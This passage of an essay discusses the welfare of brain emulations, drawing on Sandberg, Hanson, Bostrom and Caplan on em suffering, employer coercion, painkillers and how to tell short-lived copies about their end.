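Anders Sandberg, co-author of the Roadmap, proposed in "Ethics of Brain Emulations" (2014) that we should assume an emulation can have the same mental properties as the original brain, unless we have evidence that it cannot. On that assumption, a copy's pain matters when it happens, even if the copy later forgets it. H.M. was worried about his parents on the way to Boston, for example, even though he stopped worrying within a day. Forgetting the pain would still reduce the harm, because it would spare the copy some after-effects, such as dread of the next attack.

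Hanson and Bostrom disagree about how much suffering to expect. Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist, because productive people tend to be happy. Bostrom replies that owners could adjust an emulation's mood and would choose whichever mood produced the most work, which might be anxious concentration. If the most productive mood is cheerfulness, copying also multiplies good hours, and a copy might reasonably be glad to have had a pleasant eight-hour life.

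Caplan, in Econlib, asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson answers in the book that modern employers rarely use pain, which suggests that it does not work well in skilled jobs. Caplan thinks this shows only that free workers would quit, and mentions that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

Punishment could not teach learning-frozen workers a lesson, but pain could still drive them from moment to moment. An employer could also try one threat after another on copies from the same saved state until one worked, and no copy could warn the next. To detect such treatment, outsiders would have to inspect the copies while they were running or insist on records the employer could not alter.

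Sandberg also mentions that operators could completely block the output of an emulation's pain systems, giving it a perfect painkiller that living patients do not have. Blocking pain would not stop a copy from fearing its own end. If a learning-frozen worker read at nine that it would stop at five, it might be frightened, forget, and be frightened again each time it reread the note. Leaving the fact out of its notes would spare it the fear by keeping it ignorant. It would be better to tell the person before the scan, while they could still get used to the idea or refuse, so that every copy started out knowing.
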